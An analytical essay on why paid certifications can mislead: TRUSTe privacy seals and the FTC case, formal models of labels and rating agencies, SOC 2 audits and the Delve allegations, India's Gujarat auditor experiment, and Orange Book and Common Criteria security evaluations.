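TRUSTe listed 1,554 certified sites in January 2006, even though its seal was a slightly bad sign. If visitors had understood this, they would have ignored the seal, sites would have stopped paying for it, and TRUSTe would have closed. Edelman offers two explanations for its survival, both of which depend on visitors misjudging the seal.

Some visitors may learn slowly and judge the seal by the sites that held it in the past. Good early members then build a reputation that bad later members can exploit. This fits TRUSTe's history. Its early backers were trustworthy companies that preferred private certification to FTC regulation, and it began to certify more controversial sites only later. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal prominently. Other visitors may be naive and trust any seal, however bad the sites that carry it. If there are enough of them,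 a bad site can recover the fee from the extra business they bring. A seal that depends on slow learners should eventually fail as they catch up, but one that depends on naive visitors can last as long as new ones keep arriving.

Sites can test whether a seal is worth its price by showing it to a random subset of visitors. Researchers have used the same method to study how seals affect sales. Hundreds of sites renewed with TRUSTe every year, which suggests that they thought the seal was worth its price.

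If visitors learn slowly, the quality of certified sites should decline over time. Edelman recovered TRUSTe's old membership lists from the Internet Archive and checked the listed sites against SiteAdvisor's data.

| Date of list | Certified sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0.0% |
| January 1999 | 319 | 2.2% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.6% |
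| April 2004 | 1,225 | 2.3% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

The last figure is lower than the 5.4% in the main comparison, presumably because these lists include members too obscure to appear among the internet provider's top sites. The zero for 1998 is weak evidence, because even at a rate of 2%, a group of 28 sites would probably contain no bad ones. The rise from 1.8% in 2000 to 3.4% in 2006 is better evidence, since it compares two groups of about 1,500. But Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and assumed that they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. A site that cheated its visitors in 2000 and then reformed counts as trustworthy throughout, which makes the early lists look better than they were.

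### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study in September 2006. It called its process rigorous, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

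TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate does not answer Edelman's finding, which is about the quality of the sites that get the seal, not how many applicants fail. Suppose the 924 certified sites in his sample were the 88% accepted from one batch of applicants. About 1,050 sites then applied and TRUSTe rejected 126. If it rejected them without regard to quality, 5.4% of the applicants were untrustworthy. If every rejected site was untrustworthy, so were 176 of the 1,050 applicants, or 17%. Both figures exceed the 2.5% of uncertified sites that were untrustworthy, and on this reasoning, the more accurate TRUSTe's screening was, the larger the untrustworthy share of its applicants must have been.

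The other figure could reflect thorough reviews, but TRUSTe counted changes to policies along with changes to practices. Its criteria were mainly about disclosure, so a site could have met them by rewording its privacy policy. TRUSTe did not report how many applicants had to change how they treated their users.

TRUSTe also disputed Edelman's examples. He had named four members, including Direct Revenue, whose advertising software often installed itself without consent, and Maxmoolah, whose sign-up form led to 485 emails a week. TRUSTe replied that these two had left the programme and that it had listed a third by mistake. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least 8, and that the mistaken listings had lasted 17 months or longer. In a comment under the company's post, a TRUSTe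 representative agreed that the companies had left because Edelman pointed them out. She described TRUSTe's job as getting companies to change and Edelman's as weeding out the bad ones, but a visitor who sees a seal is likely to assume that TRUSTe has already weeded them out.

### The missed annual reviews

TRUSTe required sites to renew their certification every year and stated this on its website. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement over its charge that TRUSTe had failed to conduct annual reviews in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The alleged lapses began in the same year that TRUSTe defended its process as rigorous.

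The FTC also charged TRUSTe with misrepresenting its status. Until July 2008 TRUSTe was a non-profit and required its clients to say so in their privacy policies. After becoming a for-profit company, it kept certifying clients that had not updated this wording, and some clients still called it a non-profit in autumn 2013.

TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review, and agreed not to misrepresent its process or status again. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and that its chief executive regretted falling short of the company's own standards. The FTC made the settlement order final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015).

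The FTC's case was about false statements, so TRUSTe remained free to keep its criteria as low as it liked. The FTC did not say how many reviews fell due in those years, or whether the sites TRUSTe failed to review had broken any rules. The case showed that buyers could not detect the lapses themselves, because a seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had done the review.

A few years later, TRUSTe settled a similar case with the New York Attorney General, as *Privacy Certification Program Settles COPPA Violations With NYAG* recounts. TRUSTe ran an approved programme under the federal law on children's online privacy, and the programme's members could hope to avoid enforcement action. According to the Attorney General, TRUSTe failed to scan members' sites for banned third-party tracking during annual reviews and sometimes accepted members' assurances that tracking was legal.

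### The successor's AI certificate

TRUSTe's successor, TrustArc, still uses the TRUSTe name for its seals and now sells one for AI. It launched the TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification on 27 March 2024 (TrustArc, 2024), about four months before the EU's AI Act came into force. TrustArc called it the first AI certification to focus explicitly on data protection and privacy.

According to TrustArc's product page, *Responsible AI Certification*, the criteria draw on the EU act, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an AI risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within organisations. They are grouped under seven headings, including "Safe" and "Accountable and Transparent". TrustArc assesses the applicant, reports the gaps, advises on closing them, and then issues a seal and a letter of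 attestation. It promises an annual review.

In its announcement, Treasure Data (2025), a customer data company, called its certificate strong third-party validation of its fairness, transparency and accountability. A test like Edelman's would need independent data on how certified and uncertified companies use AI. That data would be harder to collect than his, because SiteAdvisor could test a website from outside, while much of what this certificate covers happens inside a company.

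### Why good firms may decline a label

Few people who see such a seal will know how hard it was to earn. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) models this situation with environmental labels as its examples, but the model applies to any pass-or-fail certificate. A product has quality Q and a label has a standard S, both between 0 and 1. The firm knows both and buyers know neither. The firm can buy the label, at a cost c, only if Q is at least S. It wants buyers' estimate of its quality, minus any label cost, to be as high as possible.

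Suppose buyers think every value of Q and S equally likely, so that they estimate an unknown product's quality at 1/2. A product of quality q meets the standard with probability q. If every firm that can get the label does so, the average quality of labelled products is

E[Q | Q ≥ S] = ∫ q · q dq ÷ ∫ q dq = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If buyers knew the standard, a labelled product would be worth 3/4 on average across all possible standards. The estimate is lower when they do not, because a label is also a sign that the standard was easy, and buyers lower their estimate of S from 1/2 to 1/3. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him as a member.

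Suppose a firm of quality 0.95 has met a standard of 0.8. If buyers knew the standard, the label would raise their estimate of the firm's quality from 0.5 to 0.9, and the firm would pay up to 0.4 for it. Because buyers don't know the standard, the label raises their estimate only to 0.67, and the firm would pay only up to 0.17. This assumes that buyers don't expect firms to have the label, so they think no worse of a firm without it. If they do expect it, they estimate an unlabelled firm's quality at 1/3, and the firm will pay up to 0.33. At any cost between 0.17 and 0.33, the market can settle with firms either buying the label or going without it.

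Adding labels reduces what buyers learn from each one. If buyers cannot tell the strict labels from the easy ones, any label proves only that the firm met the easiest standard. The model gives these results when the standards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Number of labels | Estimated quality with a label | Estimated quality without one, if buyers expect it | Most a firm would pay if buyers expect no label | Most a firm would pay if buyers expect one |
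|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With very many labels, either no firm buys one or almost every firm does to avoid looking terrible, and in either case customers learn nothing.

Good firms may also avoid a label because of who else has it. When a firm with a bad reputation displays a label, buyers conclude that the standard is easy to meet, which lowers their opinion of every other firm with that label. Harbaugh and colleagues show that a reputable firm then does better with a different label, while the disreputable firm does better using the same label as the reputable one. A new certifier therefore has good reason to sign up respected firms first.

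The privacy seals fit this model only in part. In the model, firms with bad reputations gain little from a label, yet in Edelman's data untrustworthy sites were more likely than others to hold TRUSTe's seal. Buyers in the model know which firms have bad reputations and draw the right conclusions, but most people visiting an unfamiliar website knew nothing about its owner. This may also explain why respected companies stayed. In its 2006 reply, TRUSTe named Apple, Disney and Pfizer among its members, and few of their customers would have known that Direct Revenue had recently held the same seal.

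As one remedy, Harbaugh and colleagues suggest ranking the labels clearly, as green building certificates do with gold, silver and bronze. TRUSTe's three original logos were ranked in a similar way.

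## Who pays the auditor: SOC 2 reports and auditor choice

TRUSTe depended on fees from the websites it judged, and most certifiers are paid the same way. So are the accountants who sign SOC 2 reports on how software and cloud companies protect their customers' data. Accountants are much more strictly controlled than a privacy seal company was, since they need a state licence and other accountants review their work. SOC 2 therefore shows how much trouble client payment can cause even in a profession with rules to prevent it.

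### When leniency pays

A certifier gains by passing a client that deserves to fail when

f > p · L

f is the fee the certifier keeps by being lenient, p is the chance that someone exposes the undeserved pass, and L is the future income the certifier would then lose.

Suppose an accounting firm charges $10,000 a report and would lose $1 million in later fees if someone exposed its leniency. Leniency towards one client pays only if the chance of exposure is below 1%. At 2%, the expected loss is $20,000, so the firm does better to be strict. At the same 2%, a smaller firm with $200,000 of later fees to lose has an expected loss of $4,000 and does better to be lenient.

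But a firm can lose its reputation only once, while it collects a fee for every undeserved pass. The table still uses the larger firm's figures, with an independent 2% chance that each undeserved pass is exposed.

| Undeserved passes | Fees kept | Chance of at least one exposure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 2% | $20,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | 33% | $332,000 |
| 80 | $800,000 | 80% | $801,000 |
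| 150 | $1,500,000 | 95% | $952,000 |

Cheating is unprofitable for this firm if it cheats once but profitable if it cheats 150 times, even though it would then almost certainly be caught. The calculation leaves out fines, lawsuits and the loss of a licence, so those penalties matter most for firms that sign many reports.

An accountant who writes a critical SOC 2 report usually still collects that year's fee but risks losing the next year's, because the client may hire someone else.

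### What the formal models add

A certifier can follow its own rules and still issue a worthless certificate. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a single certifier that can measure quality perfectly and announces in advance what it will publish. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sellers know their own quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect.

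If the certifier publishes each seller's exact quality, its most profitable fee is 1/4. Sellers with quality above 1/2 pay it, and the rest sell uncertified at a price equal to their average quality, 1/4. The certifier earns 1/8 per seller in the market.

If the certifier instead gives an identical certificate to everyone who pays, and buyers assume the worst of anyone without one, a certified product sells for 1/2 and an uncertified one for nothing. Every seller will therefore pay up to 1/2. The certifier earns four times as much as before, and its certificate carries no information. If some products are worth less than nothing to buyers, Lizzeri's certifier refuses to certify those and reveals nothing else, which amounts to a pass-or-fail badge with a very low bar.

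Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, found that it can make matters worse. In their model, rating agencies weigh a fee against the loss of reputation, much as in the inequality above. Bond issuers can see a proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and some investors take published ratings at face value. With two agencies, an issuer has two chances of a flattering rating and can leave an unflattering one unpublished.

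This kind of shopping works even when every certifier is honest. Suppose each one wrongly passes a bad product 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. A bad applicant has a 20% chance of getting a certificate if it can try one certifier, 36% if it can try two, and 67% if it can try five. The two papers disagree about competition mainly because, in Lizzeri's model, buyers know each certifier's disclosure rule and applicants cannot hide a bad result. Most buyers of certified products are closer to the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model.

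*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) found that fear for its reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if the agency earns a large enough share of its income from something other than the ratings in question. An agency that depends on rating complex products is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings every time. In the inequality, income from other work raises L. A large accounting firm that also audits banks has more to lose from a bad SOC 2 report than a firm that does little besides SOC 2 work.

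All of these are models, and the last two concern credit ratings. None of them measures how often certifiers are lenient.

### How a SOC 2 report is made

Accountants judge a SOC 2 client against the Trust Services Criteria, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the client decides whether to add any of the others.

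The criteria are broad, and the client chooses the controls that are supposed to satisfy them. One criterion, for example, requires controls against malicious software. One company may scan every laptop, while another stops its staff from installing programs. The accountant judges whether the chosen controls would meet the criteria. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly between three months and a year.

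In a SOC 2 report, management describes the system, lists the controls and signs an assertion that its account is accurate. The accountant describes the tests and their results and gives an opinion. An accountant who finds a problem can note an exception against one control, qualify the whole opinion or give an adverse one. Because management lists the controls, two clean reports can cover quite different ones, and a reader has to study the list to find out which.

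SOC 2 reports also circulate privately. According to Journal of Accountancy, the profession restricts them to readers with enough knowledge of the company and its system. The restriction is reasonable because a report describes a company's defences in detail, but it means few people ever see two reports from the same accountant side by side. That keeps the chance of exposing poor work low.

### Software vendors between client and accountant

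In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy published a warning from senior practitioners that a push for fast, cheap reports was endangering the credibility of SOC 2. The immediate cause was a group of software vendors, now in the dozens, whose tools collect audit evidence directly from clients' systems. The practitioners welcomed the tools, which spare clients from sending screenshots and spreadsheets, but objected to the vendors' growing control over who performs the examination and how long it takes.

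Most vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign a report. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with operations overseas, and refer clients to them. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, complained that vendors dictate how examinations proceed without understanding the standards accountants must follow. Terry O'Brien, a colleague in the group, said that any five reports from some firms would be identical apart from the client's logo.

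An audit firm has more reason to be lenient when a vendor refers clients to it. Suppose the firm that charges $10,000 a report got 60 of its other clients through one vendor, and thinks a critical report would carry a one-in-ten chance of the vendor sending all of them elsewhere. Being strict now risks the $10,000 fee from the client being audited, plus an expected loss of $60,000 from the others. If exposure would cost the firm $1 million, leniency pays until the chance of exposure reaches 7%, compared with 1% without the vendor.

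The AICPA's code already covers some of this. Practitioners told the magazine that a firm's independence could come into question if it accepts an unrealistic deadline, or if the vendor promises clients a favourable outcome. Linton added that an accountant can be liable for false claims that a third party makes on the firm's behalf. Enforcement depends on someone reporting the firm to a state board of accountancy, which a client with a clean report has no reason to do.

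Several of the people giving the warning work for established firms that compete with the high-volume ones, and they acknowledged that fees were under pressure. The vendors replied that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The article is good evidence of how the trade works, but it gives no count of defective reports, so it is weak evidence of how common they are.

### The Delve affair

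A month later an anonymous author accused one such vendor, Delve, of running much of the audit itself. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the company in 2023 after leaving MIT, and went through the start-up programme Y Combinator. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million, and Kocalar said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers.

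In late December 2025, a few hundred clients received an email alleging that Delve's audit reports were fraudulent and that a public spreadsheet linked to their drafts. Kaushik wrote to clients that the reports remained valid and that human error had made the document public. In March 2026, the pseudonymous DeepDelver (2026) published *Delve*, a long analysis of the leaked files. DeepDelver claimed to work for a former client and to have investigated with people at other client companies.

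DeepDelver's main evidence is a comparison of texts. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, an information security standard. One sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, and a sentence with the same grammatical mistake appeared in 492. All 259 Type II reports contained the same tests with the same results. They listed four controls as untestable at every client, on the ground that the relevant event had never happened. According to the reports, for instance, no client had reported a security incident or made a significant change to key staff or their responsibilities.

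Standard wording could explain why the files list identical controls, but not why they all report no significant change in key staff. If each company had a 95% chance of getting through the period without such a change, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95 to the power of 259, or about two in a million. The results in those files almost certainly do not come from 259 separate examinations.

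The files were drafts, so the text might have been a placeholder for the auditors to replace. DeepDelver alleges that audit firms signed the template unchanged. The two sides disagree on most of the important points.

| Question | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the auditors' conclusions? | Delve, before any auditor had seen the evidence | Licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports |
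| Who were the auditors? | Two firms handled over 99% of clients in a six-month period and approved whatever they received | Clients can bring their own auditor or choose one from a network of established firms that other platforms also use |
| Was the evidence real? | The platform supplied invented board minutes, risk assessments and staff records | The platform supplies templates, and clients must review and finish them |
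| Why are the reports alike? | One master template, with only a few details from each client | Clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards, so overlap is normal |

Delve gave these answers in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, which TechInformed dates to 20 March. It says customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. It does not explain why some drafts, according to DeepDelver, already contained results before clients had completed them. Kaushik later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and conceded that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He denied the main charges and blamed a coordinated cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and taken its audit tracking spreadsheet.

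Both sides therefore accept that the spreadsheet was Delve's, that it linked to draft audit reports, and that Delve had a network of auditors that clients could choose from. Kaushik also announced that Delve was removing some firms from the network and halting all automation that touched audit work, so some such automation must have existed. The claims that the auditors tested nothing and that someone at Delve intended to deceive remain allegations. The dispute over how the files leaked does not affect either claim.

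DeepDelver says that Delve cut its price for DeepDelver's own company from $15,000 to $6,000, and included ISO 27001 and a penetration test (a simulated attack), after the company threatened to go to a competitor. The company then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week, and kept quiet when those policies produced false answers to customers' questions. If the account is true, this client wanted speed and a low price and had no wish for a stricter auditor. DeepDelver also says that some of the companies that received the reports never read them, so they did not press for stricter audits either.

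Y Combinator acted on the allegations without waiting for proof. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reported that the programme had removed Delve from its directory. Hills wrote in Villpress that Y Combinator's chief executive had confirmed asking the company to leave over a breakdown of trust. Kocalar called the departure "parting ways". Delve offered clients free repeat audits, penetration tests and engagement letters from their auditors.

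LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to AI models, had used Delve for its earlier certification, according to a TechCrunch report that TechInformed cites. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia did not mention Delve. He said the company would work with Vanta, another compliance platform, and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM later announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the work was complete. The company had changed vendors but still used a vendor to prepare for the audit.

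The profession's remedies are still mostly advice. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to get written confirmation that their auditor designed its own tests, and to ask how many clients it audits a year and whether it does business with their software vendor. Before the allegations appeared, the AICPA was exploring a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a badge of quality. If firms pay for that badge, its issuer will be tempted, like any other certifier, to go easy on the firms that pay it. As of early December 2026, no court, state accountancy board or federal agency appears to have published a finding on the allegations.

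### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Delve affair cannot show whether paying auditors differently would have produced better reports, because nobody tried it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the results of trying a different way of paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits the plant, measures what comes out of its chimneys and drains, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Until the experiment, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee directly. The Board could disqualify auditors for false reports and close plants that broke the limits.

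The researchers worked with the Board and 473 plants. They left 240 in the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one for two years. It differed from the old one in several ways at once:

- **Assignment.** The researchers allotted an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer shop for one.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, whatever they found.
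- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the same measurements.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit, whereas accurate readings would have spread out on both sides of it.

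Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new one, where someone else chose and paid them. So the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

By the end, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The average effect is modest, but it is the more important result, because more accurate reports would have been of little use if nobody had acted on them. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an accurate report because the Board reserved its most severe penalties for extreme violations. In 2015 the Board made random assignment of auditors part of its own rules.

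The experiment is the best evidence available that the way a client chooses and pays its auditor causes false reports, because chance decided which plants got the new system. The effects of the individual changes can't be separated, since every plant in the new group got randomly assigned auditors, pooled payment and back-checks together. Any one of these alone might have achieved much less. The fixed fee was also higher than many auditors had been charging, so part of the improvement may have come from paying enough for a proper audit.

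The Gujarat audits had two features that SOC 2 lacks. A regulator oversaw them and could shut a plant, whereas a SOC 2 report goes to customers, who may not care about it. The Gujarat audits also relied on measurements that a second engineer with the same instrument should be able to reproduce closely, which is why back-checks worked. A back-check on a SOC 2 auditor could confirm that a laptop scan took place, but could not easily confirm a judgement that the scan was sufficient.

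### Does it help if the users pay?

Many critics of having the certified party pay want the people who rely on the certificate to pay instead. Credit ratings offer a historical test, because Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 while S&P charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the incentive to inflate ratings was strongest.

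Investors pay for ESG ratings, but an ESG agency can still have a conflict of interest if its owner sells other services to the companies it rates. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, tested for this using the 2019 takeovers of Vigeo-Eiris by Moody's and RobecoSAM by S&P Global. The two agencies did not start charging the companies they rated, but some of those companies paid the new owners for credit ratings and so became valuable customers of the same group.

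After the takeovers, the ESG agencies gave higher ratings to companies that were already paying clients of their new owners. The effect was larger for companies that did more business with the owner and smaller for companies that disclosed more about their ESG conduct. Li, Lou and Zhang found that the inflated ratings were worse at predicting future ESG news, which is evidence against the explanation that the clients had actually improved. They also found that the favoured companies went on to issue more green bonds, which fund environmental projects, and that the owners kept more of their credit rating business.

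Payment by users therefore removes one conflict of interest but leaves others. An ESG agency can belong to a group that sells something else to the companies it rates, or have some of the same shareholders as those companies. Even an agency with no such ties wants its scores to look good to subscribers. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspected this motive when Refinitiv rewrote its past ratings.

Payment by users is also hard to sustain. Subscribers can pass a rating on to people who have not paid, and one common explanation for why credit raters began charging issuers is the spread of photocopiers in the 1970s. SOC 2 has a similar problem, because a supplier with 500 customers needs one report, and no single customer has much reason to pay for an examination that the other 499 will read for free.

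Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet proposed that the issuer still pay, but to a central platform that picks the agency and passes on the fee. The Gujarat experiment did something close to this, and the arrangement solves the problem of customers who will not pay. However, the platform must have no stake in the result. A compliance vendor that collects a client's money and recommends an accountant already acts as this kind of intermediary, but it earns more when clients pass.

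## What the certificate covers: computer security evaluations and card payment rules

Changing who pays a certifier does not change what the certifier examines. The evaluators who applied the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's computer security criteria, worked for the government, and vendors complained that they were too strict. Buyers could still learn less from a certificate than they might have assumed, because it covered only one version of a product, tested against a fixed list of requirements. Certificates were also often issued when the vendor was about to replace that version.

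### The Orange Book's classes

The Defense Department wanted computers that could hold secret files while people without clearance used the same machine. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history by a security engineer who reviewed the criteria before publication, traces the need to the Air Force's airlift command around 1970. The department first paid contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and let commercial vendors meet them.

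The criteria sorted products into classes from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. The table gives Lipner's figures for how many evaluations ended in each of the other classes. Some products went through evaluation several times, in successive versions.

| Class | What it asks for, in brief | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who else reads their files | 1 |
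| C2 | Each user logs in separately, the system records what users do, and it clears storage before reusing it | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels files and users by secrecy level and enforces the labels | 28 |
| B2 | As B1, with a more orderly design and a search for hidden channels that leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A core small enough to analyse fully checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | As B3, with formal proof that the design follows the security model | 4 |

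In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it, while from B1 upwards the system controls access and stops a program from copying secret data into a file that an uncleared user can open. The evaluation centre, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), saw C2 as a starting point for existing products. Its staff called B1 the "training wheels" and expected vendors to move quickly to B2 and above.

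### How an evaluation ran

A vendor submitted a product with its documentation, and a team from the government and federally funded research centres decided which class it met. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary that the evaluators often lacked. The criteria required products to control access to "named objects", such as files and programs. Evaluators and vendors argued over whether a channel that carries messages between programs was a named object, and whether the rules covered operators who could walk up to the machine. An online forum for such questions gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000, including one from 1988 that defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant.

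IBM had reason to expect a C2 rating for its RACF product because a draft of the criteria named it as an example of that class. RACF received a C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it did not clear old data from reused storage. Evaluators later demanded detailed design documents even at C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required little design documentation. Vendors hired people to write documents that their developers never used.

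Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996 but did not obtain its C2 rating until late 1999, a few months before Windows 2000 replaced it.

### A purchasing target and a missing market

From 1984 to 1990 the centre completed only 20 evaluations, three of them at B2 or above. To create demand, a federal committee ordered agencies in 1987 to use C2 systems for national security information, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks the target achieved its stated aim. Yearly evaluations rose to a peak of 17 in 1994, and government buyers could hardly find a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation.

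Lipner's own counts suggest a smaller effect at C2. Vendors completed 12 C2 evaluations in the seven years to 1990 and 20 in the eight years after, a rise from about 1.7 a year to 2.5. B1 evaluations rose from 4 to 24, but he warns that repeat evaluations exaggerate this trend.

The target did nothing to build the market the centre had hoped for in the higher classes. Agencies that had to buy C2 gave vendors no reason to spend money on B2. Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor in 1990 for lack of buyers, and IBM gave its B2 version of the Xenix operating system to a security consultancy. Commercial customers had no use for secrecy labels, and even the military struggled with them. A Navy research project found that a message system built on the Orange Book's security model was almost unusable.

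Lipner credits the Orange Book with spreading basic features such as access controls and activity records, but he doubts that the result justified the effort and leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway. He also concludes that the government was never a large enough customer to change how vendors built their products.

### The Common Criteria

The US centre evaluated only American vendors' products, while European governments wrote their own criteria, so a company selling in both the US and Europe needed two evaluations. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to recognise one another's certificates under a single set of rules, the Common Criteria.

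An Orange Book class fixed both the features a product needed and how thoroughly evaluators checked them. The Common Criteria separate the two. The vendor writes a security target, a document that lists what the vendor claims the product does, the environment it will run in and how thoroughly the vendor wants it evaluated. The target of evaluation is the exact version and configuration being tested. A government or user group can also write a protection profile, which sets requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, and the vendor may claim to meet it.

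Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) rank the scrutiny a product receives from 1 to 7. At EAL1, a laboratory tests the product against its specification. EAL4 adds a review of the design and an independent search for obvious weaknesses. EAL7 requires formal, mathematical methods and suits extremely high-risk uses. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the vendor's claims more closely, not that the vendor claimed more, so a product with two modest claims can hold a higher level than one with twenty ambitious ones.

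In the United States, the vendor chose and paid a private laboratory to evaluate its product. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA came to run, reviewed the laboratory's work and issued the certificate. In its 2006 review of the scheme, *Information Assurance*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that a vendor could respond to a flaw by taking the affected feature out of the evaluation, and the laboratory could then truthfully pass the rest.

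### The Windows 2000 certificate

Microsoft received an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002, after three years of work and millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). The laboratory tested it against the Controlled Access Protection Profile. Microsoft's *Overview* of the certificate explains that this profile replaced the old C2 requirements.

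That profile assumes friendly users and competent administrators. It covers careless or casual attempts to break in, but not determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, explained in the widely circulated critique *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that in practice this meant keeping the machine off the internet, not running email on it, and installing software only from completely trusted developers. Few owners of Windows 2000 used it that way. The profile described its setting as "moderate" risk, and in *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002) Shapiro called such wording a form of grade inflation, meant to keep vendors from thinking assurance was impossibly hard.

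The certificate also covered only specific versions. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists three editions, each with Service Pack 3 and one particular fix. Installing the next security update made a machine safer but took it out of the certified configuration.

In August 2003, less than ten months after Windows 2000 received its certificate, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP. The certificate remained true because it applied only under conditions that excluded a worm from the open internet. A buyer could have learned this from the security target and the profile, but most people saw only the rating, "EAL4".

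### Cost, delay and missing evidence

Estimates of the cost and duration of certification vary. Laboratories' figures in GAO's review put evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4 below about $350,000 and 25 months. Young's university lecture, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, gives $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. Jackson's magazine column, *The Common Criteria* (2007), cites $250,000 and two years as typical. Some of the difference in duration arises because laboratories did not count the roughly six months vendors spent on paperwork before testing began.

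GAO found 142 products in evaluation in February 2006, with five to seven more entering each month. If the number in evaluation had been steady, the average stay would have been about 142 ÷ 6, or 24 months. The number was growing, so this is only an approximation, but it is consistent with the longer estimates.

Delay reduces a certificate's value even when the evaluation is perfect. Suppose a vendor releases a new version every R months and the certificate arrives D months after release. The newest version then has a certificate for this share of the time:

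share = 1 − D ÷ R, or zero if D is greater than R

FCW's *GAO* (2006), a trade press report on the review, cites a Cisco manager who said 10 to 18 months was common. If a new version comes out every 24 months, a 10-month delay means the newest version is certified 58% of the time, and an 18-month delay means 25%. Windows 2000 went on sale in February 2000 and was certified 32 months later, when Windows XP had already replaced it on desktops. Its server successor arrived in April 2003, so on servers the certified version was the newest for about six months out of 38.

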